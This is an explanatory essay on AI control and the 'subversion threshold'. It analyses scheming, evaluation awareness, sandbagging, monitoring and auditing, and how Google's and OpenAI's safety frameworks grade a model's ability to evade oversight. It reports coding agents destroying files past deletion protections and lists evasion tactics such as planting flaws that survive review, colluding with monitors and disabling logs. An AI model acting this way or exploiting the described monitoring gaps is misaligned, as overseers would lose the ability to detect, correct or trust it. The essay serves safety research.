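# Ability to Evade Human Oversight as a Threshold for Dangerous AI

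## Why the AI control approach asks what a model could get away with

AI control is an approach to AI safety that aims to make a model safe to use through outside safeguards, even if the model is trying to defeat them. These safeguards include monitoring, limits on what the model can access, and human review of its work. Under this approach, a model counts as dangerous once it could get past its safeguards and cause serious harm if it tried, whether or not it is inclined to. That level of ability is called the *subversion threshold*, and it depends on the safeguards as well as the model.

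The approach matters most for AI agents. An agent is a language model with access to tools, so that it can act as well as answer: it can search files, run programs, send messages and carry a task through many steps with little help. The companies that build these models also put them to work internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. (METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.)

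A coding agent at one of these companies reads the company's code, proposes changes, runs experiments on the company's computers and sometimes helps test the next model. An engineer might give it a task in the morning and look over the result in the afternoon. Nobody reads every step in between, because the agent is meant to save that time.

### Misalignment and scheming

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, distinguishes misuse, mistakes and misalignment. It would be misuse if an employee with a grudge told an AI agent to write attack software, a mistake if the agent deleted a database because nobody had told it that the database was in use, and misalignment if the agent knowingly did something harmful that its developer never wanted. The paper separates misuse from misalignment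 by who has the bad intent, because defending against a hostile user takes different measures from defending against a hostile model.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a broad sense. They count a harm as misalignment when its cause lies in the model or its training, so that one could in principle predict the harm from the model's internal activity. The model need not be malicious or able to put the reason into words.

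Their own example of how this could come about also involves a coding agent. The developer rewards the agent according to how many of its proposed code changes go into use. The developer wants good code, but the agent learns to aim for getting its changes accepted. As long as reviewers look closely, both goals lead to much the same work. Then the developer, pleased with the results, gives the agent more permissions and reviews its work less. The two goals now lead to different behavior, and the agent has a reason to weaken the review process.

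A model is *scheming* when it appears to cooperate while covertly pursuing aims its developers would reject. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents outside the laboratory, defines scheming more briefly as covert misalignment and reports cases in which coding agents bypassed deletion protections and destroyed important files. Much misalignment is not scheming. For example, an agent that flatters its users is misaligned in a small way, and one that openly refuses a task isn't hiding anything.

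Estimates of how likely a model is to scheme still rest on judgement. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimated a chance of about 25% that a somewhat better-than-human model would perform well in training partly as a strategy for gaining power later. His estimate assumes standard training methods, long and varied real-world tasks, and a model that pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. Shah and colleagues break the path to scheming into steps. They think it very likely that models will learn to plan, and they note that flawed rewards are very common. They doubt more whether training would leave a model with an unwanted long-term goal, which they rate anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. They had seen no example of this when they wrote.

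### Why good behaviour proves little

*Capability* is what a model could do if it tried, and *propensity* is what it tends to do. The coding agent may be able to hide a flaw in a long code change but have no tendency to do so. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, points out that a loss of human control over AI would require both. METR's report asks about means, motive and opportunity. Opportunity is the added condition, and it covers whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards in place.

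*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt it. If the coding agent would never sabotage anything, its skill at sabotage matters little in practice. This might seem a good reason to measure propensity instead, by putting the agent in a tempting situation and watching what it does.

The UK government's AI Security Institute did roughly this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated a coding assistant working inside an AI company and gave it safety research tasks, such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing monitors for another model. Every task left room to do the work badly on purpose. They tested four models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5) and confirmed no case of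 sabotage. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but all the ones that people checked were false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused tasks, and did so openly.

That is evidence in the models' favour. But a scheming model has a reason to behave well when its developers are watching. Souly and colleagues say they might have missed a model with a propensity for sabotage, because it might act only where it was highly confident of escaping detection.

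To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its coding agent is a schemer. An honest agent passes the behaviour tests 99% of the time, and a schemer, which has a strong incentive to pass, does so 95% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the agent is a schemer drops from 10% to about 9.6%. If schemers passed only 20% of the time, a pass would lower it to about 2.2%. A test is useful to the extent that the two kinds of agent behave differently in it, and scheming is the one fault that tends to remove that difference. Repeating the test helps little, since a schemer that passes once for strategic reasons will probably do so again.

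The argument applies only if a model can tell, or at least suspect, that it is being tested. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. In the UK institute's scenarios, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it could reason at length first. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. These figures cover only what the models wrote down. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

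Awareness of being tested also changes what models do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Covert behaviour increased when the experimenters suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and decreased when they inserted reasoning about being in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator no longer trusted its own results.

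A model that behaves differently under test is not necessarily a schemer. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that respond to accidental features of a test from models that use those features to pursue different goals in different settings, and argues that the two look the same within the test. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it has worked out that nothing there has consequences. Behaviour tests can still expose a clumsy or careless model, but they are weak at detecting the kind of model that the control approach is meant to guard against.

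### Assuming the worst

The nonprofit Redwood Research introduced the control approach in late 2023. Its overview, *AI Control*, calls a model controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is egregiously misaligned. Under this approach, the developer of the coding agent assumes the agent has bad intent and asks only how much harm it could do. Shah and colleagues treat the model as an "untrusted insider", a term from computer security.

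The assumption makes measurement easier. Testers cannot make a scheming model reveal its aims, but they can instruct or train a model to attempt some harmless stand-in for real damage and count how often it succeeds. The model might still underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Shah and colleagues expect sandbagging to be considerably harder to keep up when developers train the model directly on examples of good performance.

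The approach will classify many harmless models as dangerous, because two agents with the same skills get the same verdict even if one of them would never do any harm. A finding that the coding agent *could* get a harmful change past its reviewers gives no estimate of how likely it is to do so. However, the developer does not first have to settle whether Carlsmith's 25% is too high or too low. When the evidence on propensity is this poor, that seems a reasonable tradeoff, provided nobody later reads the result as a forecast.

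If a model is weak enough, the developer can skip most of this and make an *inability argument*, which is that the model is safe because it cannot cause the harm, whatever its aims. Shah and colleagues thought in April 2025 that this argument applied to the models of the time, but warned that it might soon stop applying. Once it no longer applies, the developer has to base the case for safety on the safeguards.

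### Monitoring, trusted models and auditing

Monitoring means software reads the agent's actions and, where possible, its written reasoning, during the work or soon after. A cheap monitor can score everything and pass only the most suspicious cases to a more expensive monitor or a person.

A trusted model is a weaker AI that the developer judges unlikely to scheme. It reviews the stronger agent's work and can replace a suspicious step with a safer one of its own. The developer uses a weaker reviewer because a stronger one might itself be misaligned and let the agent's bad work through, but a weaker model may not understand everything it reviews.

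Auditing is a slower, more thorough investigation of a flagged action after it has happened. People, often with help from AI tools, try to establish whether the agent was working against its developer. An audit cannot undo damage, but it can lead the developer to shut the agent down before it tries again.

The coding agent can get away with a harmful action only if the action looks ordinary to both the monitor and the trusted model, and does its damage before any audit uncovers it.

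OpenAI has monitored its own coding agents in this way. The trade outlet SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that the system had covered tens of millions of agent sessions over five months. No real session triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. OpenAI also said that the monitor caught every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging evidence about behaviour that people notice, but an agent able to fool both the monitor and the employees would have left the same record. Ruling that out requires finding out what the agent could hide if it tried.

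### Helping an attacker, and acting alone

Developers were already setting capability thresholds before the control approach existed, mostly with misuse in mind. A *misuse threshold* marks the point at which a model would give a human attacker enough help to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind, for example, identifies the capabilities an attacker would need and ties each threshold to a score on a set of tests. The attacker supplies the intent, and may also supply money, equipment and skills the model lacks.

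A *takeover threshold* is the point at which a model, perhaps running as many copies, could by itself gain power that human institutions could no longer take away. Here the model has to supply everything itself or get people to supply it. Shah and colleagues therefore infer that if a model is too weak at hacking to cause harm even in the hands of a skilled person, it probably cannot cause harm by hacking on its own either. The reverse doesn't follow, because a model may greatly help a skilled hacker and still fail at the hacker's part of the job.

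Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current methods for making a model follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because those humans may have terrible goals. They list control methods among the measures that could reduce that risk.

The subversion threshold fits neither description. It involves no human attacker, so it isn't a misuse threshold, and the model has to overcome one developer's safeguards rather than the world's institutions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a proposal to grade losses of control by severity and persistence. If the coding agent hides a minor flaw for a week, the loss is small on both scales, while takeover is at the far end of both. A model at the subversion threshold could cause serious harm, but the definition doesn't require that the harm last or that people be unable to regain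 control.

A model that could evade its overseers might also be close to being able to defeat humanity if it works inside an AI company, because an agent that has escaped its safeguards there is near large amounts of computing power and the research that produces the next model. But getting one harmful change past one company's reviewers is much easier than holding out against governments that have noticed and want to stop it.

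There is little direct evidence on whether AI systems could cause a full loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes recent test results as evidence about component capabilities, such as self-copying and resistance to shutdown, not as evidence that current systems could cause such a loss. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the available tests and finds only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios, which it attributes to immature tests rather than low risk.

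## The threshold as a relation between a model and its safeguards

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. If the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, the diamond is safe wherever it is. If he is an able adult in jail, it is safe only as long as the jail holds him. In an inability argument, the model is like the infant. The subversion threshold is the point at which the prisoner becomes skilled enough to escape his particular jail, so locating it requires studying the jail as well as the prisoner.

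A short formula captures the idea. Let R(M, S, D) be the highest probability of serious harm that a model M could reach under safeguards S in a deployment D if it tried. Let e be the highest probability of that harm that the developer or a regulator will accept. The model has crossed the subversion threshold when

R(M, S, D) > e.

R is a maximum because a scheming model would have many plans to choose from. A coding agent might hide a flaw in a long code change, copy itself to an outside computer or spoil the training data of the next model. R is the chance of success of the best plan the model could both find and carry out. In describing control arguments (arguments that a system is safe given the measures around it), Clymer and colleagues make the same cautious assumption that at least some models will pursue their best available strategy.

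To count towards R, a plan has to get past the safeguards and also do the damage. An agent that is very good at hiding has a low R if its job gives it nothing important to damage. Shah and colleagues make a related point about tests for the abilities that any schemer needs, such as understanding its own situation and acting subtly. With these tests, a developer doesn't have to design a separate one for every kind of harm, but models will probably reach worrying scores before they can cause any particular harm.

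Nobody can calculate R precisely. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) express the risk from scheming as a product of probabilities, but warn that any numbers put into it today would very likely be miscalibrated. They use the notation to organize their reasoning, and R is useful in the same way.

### What each variable covers

M is the model together with its scaffolding, the software that lets it plan, take notes and use tools. Better scaffolding can raise R even if the model does not change. Clymer and colleagues point out that techniques such as step-by-step reasoning have substantially increased what language models can do, and that testers are unlikely to find the best scaffolding for a given task. A model may also learn while in use. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety, for example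 by checking that the model fails even at easier versions of a dangerous task.

S covers the monitoring, trusted-model checks, audits, access limits and human responses. The human responses matter because they determine how many attempts the model gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt at sabotage has a 0.5% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of getting the model shut down. Otherwise nothing happens and the model can try again. A model that keeps trying has a 0.5 / (0.5 + 20), or about 2.4%, chance of succeeding before it is shut down. If better auditing raises the chance of a shutdown to 60% per attempt, that figure falls to about 0.8%, even though each attempt is as likely to succeed as before.

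D is the job, including what the model works on, which systems it can reach, how many copies run and for how long. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides it into deployment context, affordances and permissions. A connection to the company's database is an affordance, a resource through which the agent can affect the world. Permissions determine whether the agent may change the database or only read it. The developer can count an access limit under S or D, but not both. Time belongs in D because a longer deployment gives the model more chances to evade oversight. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators reassess a system before its developer extends the period of use.

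The limit e is a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, so testing a model cannot determine it. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example limit for a catastrophe and recommend lower limits for worse outcomes. Aviation regulators already use a similar approach, with a grid that sets the severity of an accident against its likelihood. If a developer lowers e from 1% to 0.1%, a model may cross the threshold even though its skills and safeguards have not changed.

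The formula also implicitly assumes that models can be ranked on a single scale, as the term "capability level" suggests, but one model may be better at hacking and another at avoiding suspicion. Shah and colleagues say that different severe harms depend on different capabilities, so there is no single level at which they all become possible. R gives a clear ranking of models for a given harm, deployment and set of safeguards, but the ranking may change if any of these changes.

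### Three meanings of "could evade oversight"

People who say that a model could evade oversight may have quite different safeguards in mind.

They may mean basic oversight, such as an automatic scan of the agent's actions and an occasional look by an engineer. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places one of its warning levels here. Or they may mean the safeguards a particular company has in place now, in which case the statement is as much about the company as the model. The most demanding meaning is that the model could evade the best safeguards its developer could afford while keeping the model useful. In the formula, R then stays above e for every such set of safeguards.

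The condition about usefulness is necessary because a developer can make almost any model safe by locking it in a sealed computer and ignoring its output, or by having trusted people check every action. Balesni and colleagues note that agents may take so many actions that a full human review would be extremely expensive. If the engineer has to read every line the coding agent writes and work out the reason for it, she might as well do the work herself.

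The safeguards a developer can practically use depend partly on its competitors. Bengio and colleagues describe a trade-off between releasing products quickly and investing in risk reduction, which is harder for a company in a close race than for one with a comfortable lead. The options also change with technology. Shah and colleagues expect monitoring to benefit from more capable AI, so the best practical safeguards may be better next year than this year, but only if the developer can trust the stronger monitors.

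As models improve, they will normally be able to evade basic oversight first, then a company's current safeguards, then the best safeguards it could afford. The first two levels are the same at a company that has only basic oversight, so a model that can evade basic oversight there can evade every safeguard in place. The last two are the same at a company that already uses the best safeguards it can afford, so it has no stronger ones to add if a model can evade them.

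The level at which a model could cause serious harm without safeguards is lower than all three. A model below that level is like the infant in the robber story. Clymer and colleagues require the claim that a model is below it to hold in any realistic setting, including on unmonitored servers with a great deal of computing power. If that claim does not hold, the developer has started to depend on safeguards, a shift that *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted. The model has not subverted anything, and may be far from able to.

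### Two models under three sets of safeguards

A hypothetical example shows how far apart the levels can be. A developer accepts a 1% chance of serious harm over a deployment (e = 1%). It estimates R for two models under weak safeguards (basic oversight), medium safeguards (what it uses today) and strong safeguards (the best it could afford).

| Invented values of R | Weak safeguards | Medium safeguards | Strong safeguards |
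|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Model B | 60% | 15% | 3% |

Model A exceeds the threshold under weak and medium safeguards but not under strong ones, while model B exceeds it under all three. Asking only whether the models could evade basic oversight, or even the developer's current safeguards, would not distinguish them. But the developer can make model A acceptable by strengthening its safeguards. For model B, it would have to reduce the model's access, use a different model, or find a convincing reason to believe that model B would not try to evade them.

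Model B is more capable than model A in every column, but it poses a smaller risk under strong safeguards (3%) than model A does under medium ones (4%). A developer that replaces model A with model B and upgrades its safeguards from medium to strong at the same time therefore reduces its risk, though the risk still exceeds the developer's own limit.

The result also depends on e. With a limit of 5%, model A would be acceptable under the company's current safeguards and model B under the strong ones. With the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues use as an example, neither model would be acceptable anywhere in the table.

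These numbers are based on the assumption that safeguards work less well against a more capable model. Going from weak to strong safeguards cuts model A's chances by a factor of 40, but model B's by a factor of only 20. The assumption is plausible, since Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap between a model and its overseer widens. If it holds in practice, a developer cannot assume that an improvement measured on last year's model will be as large on this year's.

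### One model, different verdicts

Suppose two companies use model A for the same work, one with strong safeguards and the other with medium ones. The model is safe at the first company and dangerous at the second. No test of the model alone could reveal this difference, which is a good reason to assess companies as well as models. In its early 2026 pilot, METR assessed each developer's internal monitoring along with its most capable models. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company had released anything.

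A favourable verdict also applies only to the model and safeguards that were assessed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a control argument for a system that is capable of serious harm but restricted from causing it. The argument needs two further premises: nobody will modify the system so that it can use those capabilities, and nobody will steal its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. If thieves take model A from the careful company, they get it without the company's safeguards, and the 0.5% figure no longer applies.

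Wider use can push a model past the threshold even if its capabilities stay the same. Suppose three teams each run a copy of model A under strong safeguards, and each copy's attempt at harm would have an independent 0.5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5%, compared with just under 1% for two teams. The true figure could be lower, because a developer that catches one copy can shut down the others. If all three attempts would succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success stays at 0.5%, but a success would mean harm in three places.

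More permissions can have the same effect within a single team. An engineer who is tired of approving small changes may let the coding agent deploy them without review. The model is no better at sabotage than before, but it now has one fewer person to get past. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires, and weighing the benefit of each additional permission against the loss of oversight. They also expect that very advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. If so, a developer should calculate R from the access a model could obtain, which may be more than it starts with.

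### Which harms count

"Serious harm" is the least settled part of the definition. Balesni and colleagues list outcomes that a developer might treat as unacceptable: an agent gains the ability to run programs without monitoring during a high-stakes deployment, poisons a later model's training data without anyone noticing, significantly delays safety research, or gains access to large-scale lethal weapons. A model might be capable of the first long before the last, so its R could be high or low depending on which outcomes the developer counts.

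Shah and colleagues deliberately leave the boundary open. They exclude harms that happen regularly, such as a fatal car crash, and include any that would permanently destroy humanity. They think society, not Google DeepMind, should decide where the boundary falls between these extremes.

Stix and colleagues tried to put the range in dollars. They reviewed 130 works and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to price. They call an event a *deviation* if it is fairly easy to contain, *bounded* loss of control if it does great damage but people can still contain it at some cost, and *strict* loss of control if it is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated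 a cyberattack on data as a national event if it caused at least that much in losses. Extinction is at the top of their scale, at about $550 trillion. They acknowledge that money is a crude measure of such harm, but the top of the scale is nearly 400,000 times the lower boundary, and a developer could reasonably call anything in that range serious.

This choice determines how close the subversion threshold is to the takeover threshold. If R counts every loss above $1.4 billion, a model could cross the subversion threshold while far from able to take over. If R counts only takeover, a model crosses it only when it could take over despite the safeguards. In a current example, METR's report concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. Whether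 those agents had crossed the threshold depends on whether a small, fragile rogue deployment already counts as a serious harm.

A takeover would be a serious harm, so the chance of takeover cannot be higher than the chance of serious harm. If both have the same limit, a model cannot exceed the limit for takeover before it exceeds the limit for serious harm. But Clymer and colleagues want lower limits for worse outcomes, and a lower limit for takeover can make a model reach it much sooner. Suppose model B, under strong safeguards, has a 3% chance of causing serious harm and a 0.01% chance of takeover (both figures are invented). With a limit of 1% for each, it exceeds the limit for serious harm and is far below the limit for takeover. If a regulator accepts only a 0.001% chance of takeover, the model exceeds both limits.

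### Why measure capability

R does not include an estimate of how likely the model is to try, though a full account of the risk would. Balesni and colleagues include it in their account, which multiplies three probabilities: that the model can scheme, that it will scheme if it can, and that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does.

R is a ceiling on the last of these, because it assumes the model picks the best plan available to it. The other two probabilities cannot be greater than 1. So the whole product cannot be greater than R, and a developer who has shown that R is below 1% has also shown that the risk from scheming is below 1%. Under strong safeguards, model A poses at most a 0.5% risk whether the chance that it is a schemer is 5% or 95%. The developer can be completely wrong about the model's aims without exceeding its limit. (The ceiling covers only harm that the model causes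 on purpose. Mistakes and misuse by people need their own analysis.)

A propensity test currently offers no comparable protection. Balesni and colleagues' formula includes the chance that a model will scheme, but they consider the science too immature for a safety case to rest mainly on it. Shah and colleagues say there are no reliable methods yet for assessing how misaligned a model is. They add that even if a model doesn't recognise a test, its misaligned behaviour may appear only in response to rare inputs that testers never produce. A coding agent could behave perfectly in ten thousand simulated tasks and still misbehave when it meets an input that none of them included.

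Testers can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to use it, but they can't easily prove that it has none, because the model may have a plan they never thought of. Clymer and colleagues say that a developer must therefore argue that its testers are about as good as the model at finding harmful strategies. The testers' results give only a lower bound on R. Still, a capability test does not depend on the model revealing its aims.

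Model B shows the downside of ignoring propensity. Its R is 3% under strong safeguards, so it fails. But if the chance that it would scheme is 10%, the actual risk is at most 0.3%, well within the limit. If model B is honest, the developer has given up a useful model or added safeguards it didn't need, without gaining any safety, and will probably never find out.

The safeguards determine how much a developer would need to know about the model's aims to avoid this mistake. The risk stays within the limit as long as the chance of scheming is no higher than e divided by R. For model B under strong safeguards, that maximum is one in three. With Carlsmith's estimate of 25%, used here only as an illustration, the risk would be at most 0.75% and the model would pass. With an estimate of 40%, the risk could be as high as 1.2%, and the developer could no longer be sure of staying within its limit.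 Reasonable people could hold either estimate, so a developer who lets propensity decide this case is relying on a number that nobody knows how to measure. Under weak safeguards, the chance of scheming would have to be below one in sixty, and present evidence could hardly support that much confidence. Strong safeguards therefore reduce both the harm a schemer could cause and the importance of knowing whether the model is a schemer.

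A developer can combine the two kinds of evidence by testing capability first and considering propensity only for models that turn out to be dangerously capable. Google's framework allows something like this. The company may still accept a model that has reached the warning level for evading basic oversight if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it a material risk. This avoids rejecting some honest models, but it relies on propensity evidence, the weaker kind, for the models where a mistake would do the most damage.

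## How developers and governments have written the threshold down

A company's safety framework is its published policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. Google's and OpenAI's frameworks cover the ability to evade oversight, as do California's and the European Union's rules for AI companies. These texts differ in the safeguards they assume (S in the formula), the harm they name and what they require when a model crosses the threshold. None gives a figure for e, the highest acceptable probability of harm, so someone has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

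### Google's two levels

Google introduced its two levels in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in February 2025. In version 3.0, from that September, Google placed them in a chapter on misalignment that it described as exploratory and "illustrative only". Both concern instrumental reasoning, which means working out what steps would serve a goal.

Level 1 combines situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant facts about the setting in which the model is running, with stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches Level 1 when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". For example, a coding agent would need to know which of its actions a monitor reads and be able to act on that knowledge.

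A model reaches Level 2 when Google cannot detect or rule out the same outcome even when it monitors the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning.

For a model at Level 1, Google suggested an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning during high-stakes work inside the company. A model reaches Level 2 roughly when that monitor is no longer enough. Google suggested no remedy for Level 2 and wrote only that it was researching the problem.

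Reaching either level had no fixed consequences in version 3.0. Google did not say when the risk would be acceptable or recommend how strongly to protect the model against theft, though it did both for models with dangerous abilities in biology or hacking.

### What "we cannot rule out" means

The phrase puts the burden of proof on the developer. In the formula, a model crosses the threshold when R is greater than e, but under Google's wording it crosses when Google cannot show that R is low enough.

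Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google accepts a 1% risk and its tests put R for a new model between 0.2% and 3%. The true value may well be 0.3%, but Google can't rule out 3%, so the model has reached the level. If better tests narrow the range to between 0.2% and 0.8%, the model drops back below the level even though it hasn't changed. If a later version learns to recognise tests, its results become less reliable and the range widens, so that version may reach the level for that reason alone.

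This is a sensible rule for a risk that is so hard to measure, but it lets Google decide how much evidence is enough to rule something out. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and the rule doesn't specify a number of tests or a degree of confidence, so a company in a hurry could accept weak evidence.

The harm in the phrase is also unclear. Google mentions only a significant loss of human control, not deaths or financial losses. If the coding agent switched off its own activity log for a week and did nothing else, it would cause no damage, but its developer could not have known what it was doing that week. Whether this counts depends on how one reads "significantly".

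Google also defines the level assuming weaker safeguards than it may have, so a model can reach the level and still pose little risk at a company that already monitors the model's reasoning. Google doesn't define "basic oversight mechanisms". If every company routinely monitored its models' reasoning, one could argue that such monitoring had become basic, and the level would then be harder to reach even though its wording hadn't changed.

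### From an exploratory level to a tracked one

In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google made Level 1 a regular part of its process. It renamed the level Stealth and Situational Awareness and left the wording almost unchanged. It also introduced a distinction between *critical* levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and *tracked* levels, at which the harm would be significant but not severe. Google doesn't specify a number of deaths or a dollar amount for either.

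Stealth and Situational Awareness is a tracked level, so Google therefore holds that a model could significantly undermine human control without causing severe harm. That is reasonable if the loss of control is brief or affects only one system. But the definition has no upper limit, so it also covers a model that might be able to take over the world, since Google could not rule out that such a model would significantly undermine human control.

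When a model reaches the level, Google now has to periodically assess the misalignment risk that remains after its safeguards, considering the model's abilities and tendencies and the company's defences. These assessments cover high-risk uses inside Google, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning in high-risk work. Google has to find the remaining risk acceptable before it releases the model or uses it for high-risk internal work, but not before it develops the model further.

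Google makes several commitments for critical levels that it doesn't make for the tracked level. For a model at a critical level, it writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. It sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level so that a model doesn't reach the level unnoticed between assessments. It also recommends a specific level of security, and it aims to inform governments if the model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

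Google now places two critical levels for AI research above Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches the *acceleration* level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the *automation* level when it can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Google recommends stronger protection against theft for the automation level, because anyone with such a model and enough computing power could soon build much more powerful ones.

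Version 3.1 has no equivalent of the old Level 2, and neither of its critical levels mentions stealth. A model that could evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, but was a mediocre researcher, would have been at Level 2 in version 3.0. In version 3.1 it would be at the tracked level, together with models that can only get past basic oversight.

Google had explained the link between the two subjects in version 3.0, writing that the ability to speed up AI research might indicate a greater ability to undermine human control. This is plausible, because a model that can replace a research team can probably also work out how a monitor functions, and it would have access to valuable systems. But R depends on whether the model can get past the safeguards, and skill at research is only indirect evidence of that. Dropping Level 2 removed the only level that directly described evasion of a stronger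 safeguard.

### OpenAI's research category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets formal thresholds for three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI calls these Tracked Categories, and unlike Google's tracked level, they are the ones it takes most seriously. Each has a *High* threshold, at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and a *Critical* threshold, at which it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level.

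OpenAI put the ability to evade oversight under Research Categories rather than among its three Tracked Categories. Research Categories are for abilities that need more study or that could weaken OpenAI's protection against other dangers. OpenAI calls this one Undermining Safeguards and defines it as a model's "ability and propensity" to act against the safeguards placed on it. Examples are deceiving people, colluding with the models that oversee it, and gradually planting weaknesses in the safeguards' code.

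Undermining Safeguards has no High or Critical level, so the category sets no point at which deployment or development has to stop. If a model is High or Critical in one of the three formal categories, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards are adequate despite any ability or tendency to undermine them that it has found in the model. The framework requires no response to this category for other models.

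The reasoning is similar to the point that an agent with nothing important to damage has a low R however well it hides. An agent that can evade a monitor is much more dangerous if it can also break into power stations. But this approach may miss some cases. A coding agent below the High level in all three categories could still quietly sabotage a company's safety research, and nothing in OpenAI's response to this category would apply to it.

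The definition includes propensity, which the control approach leaves out. This may make little difference in practice, because OpenAI says its safeguards must withstand the discovered "capability and/or propensity". The requirement therefore covers a model that is able to evade the safeguards but has shown no tendency to do so.

OpenAI has a firmer rule for cybersecurity. Before it uses a model at the High level widely inside the company, it requires safeguards against misalignment. This is because a model that is good at hacking and can act alone for long periods might get past technical restrictions, such as monitoring and isolated test environments, and OpenAI might then be unable to track or reduce any other risk. The rule comes close to a subversion threshold, but it covers only models that are good at hacking, so it could miss an agent that evades oversight by writing harmful code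 that looks ordinary to a reviewer.

OpenAI also lists five claims it could make to show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm:

- The model cannot carry out the task on its own.
- It reliably acts on human values.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People and AI monitors would catch it.
- It lacks the access it would need.

The first is an inability argument, and the last two rely on control. The second and third depend on evidence about the model's propensities, so a developer that uses either has to trust the model's behaviour in tests.

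This framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so a model could evade its overseers and do a billion dollars in damage without causing the kind of harm the framework is meant to prevent.

### OpenAI's tiers for loss of control

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The harms it covers include any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. This dollar limit is at least a hundred times lower than the one in the *Preparedness Framework*.

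OpenAI defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition covers cases in which a model evades the controls of its developer or user, and acts by a model on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. OpenAI then describes three tiers of capability.

| Tier | General ability | Ability to deceive or evade | OpenAI's examples |
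|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks reliably, but falls short of expert humans | Has basic situational awareness when testers draw it out, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios | Finishes well-defined coding tasks; may subtly underperform when told to |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks, with some strengths and weaknesses | Can reliably avoid detection by a variety of evaluation methods and can evade monitoring of its reasoning | Completes whole software projects; plants flaws that survive expert review; exploits gaps in monitoring if it has an incentive |
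| 3 | Beats the best experts at most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Is so stealthy that monitoring of the model and its reasoning cannot reliably reveal or exclude an escape from human control | Carries out detailed plans undetected; gains resources while people actively try to stop it |

At a company that monitors its models well, Tier 2 is the closest tier to the subversion threshold. Tier 3 is nearer to takeover capability, because the model can keep growing while people resist. Tier 3's description of monitoring is also close to Google's old Level 2, so an idea that Google dropped in April 2026 remains in OpenAI's framework.

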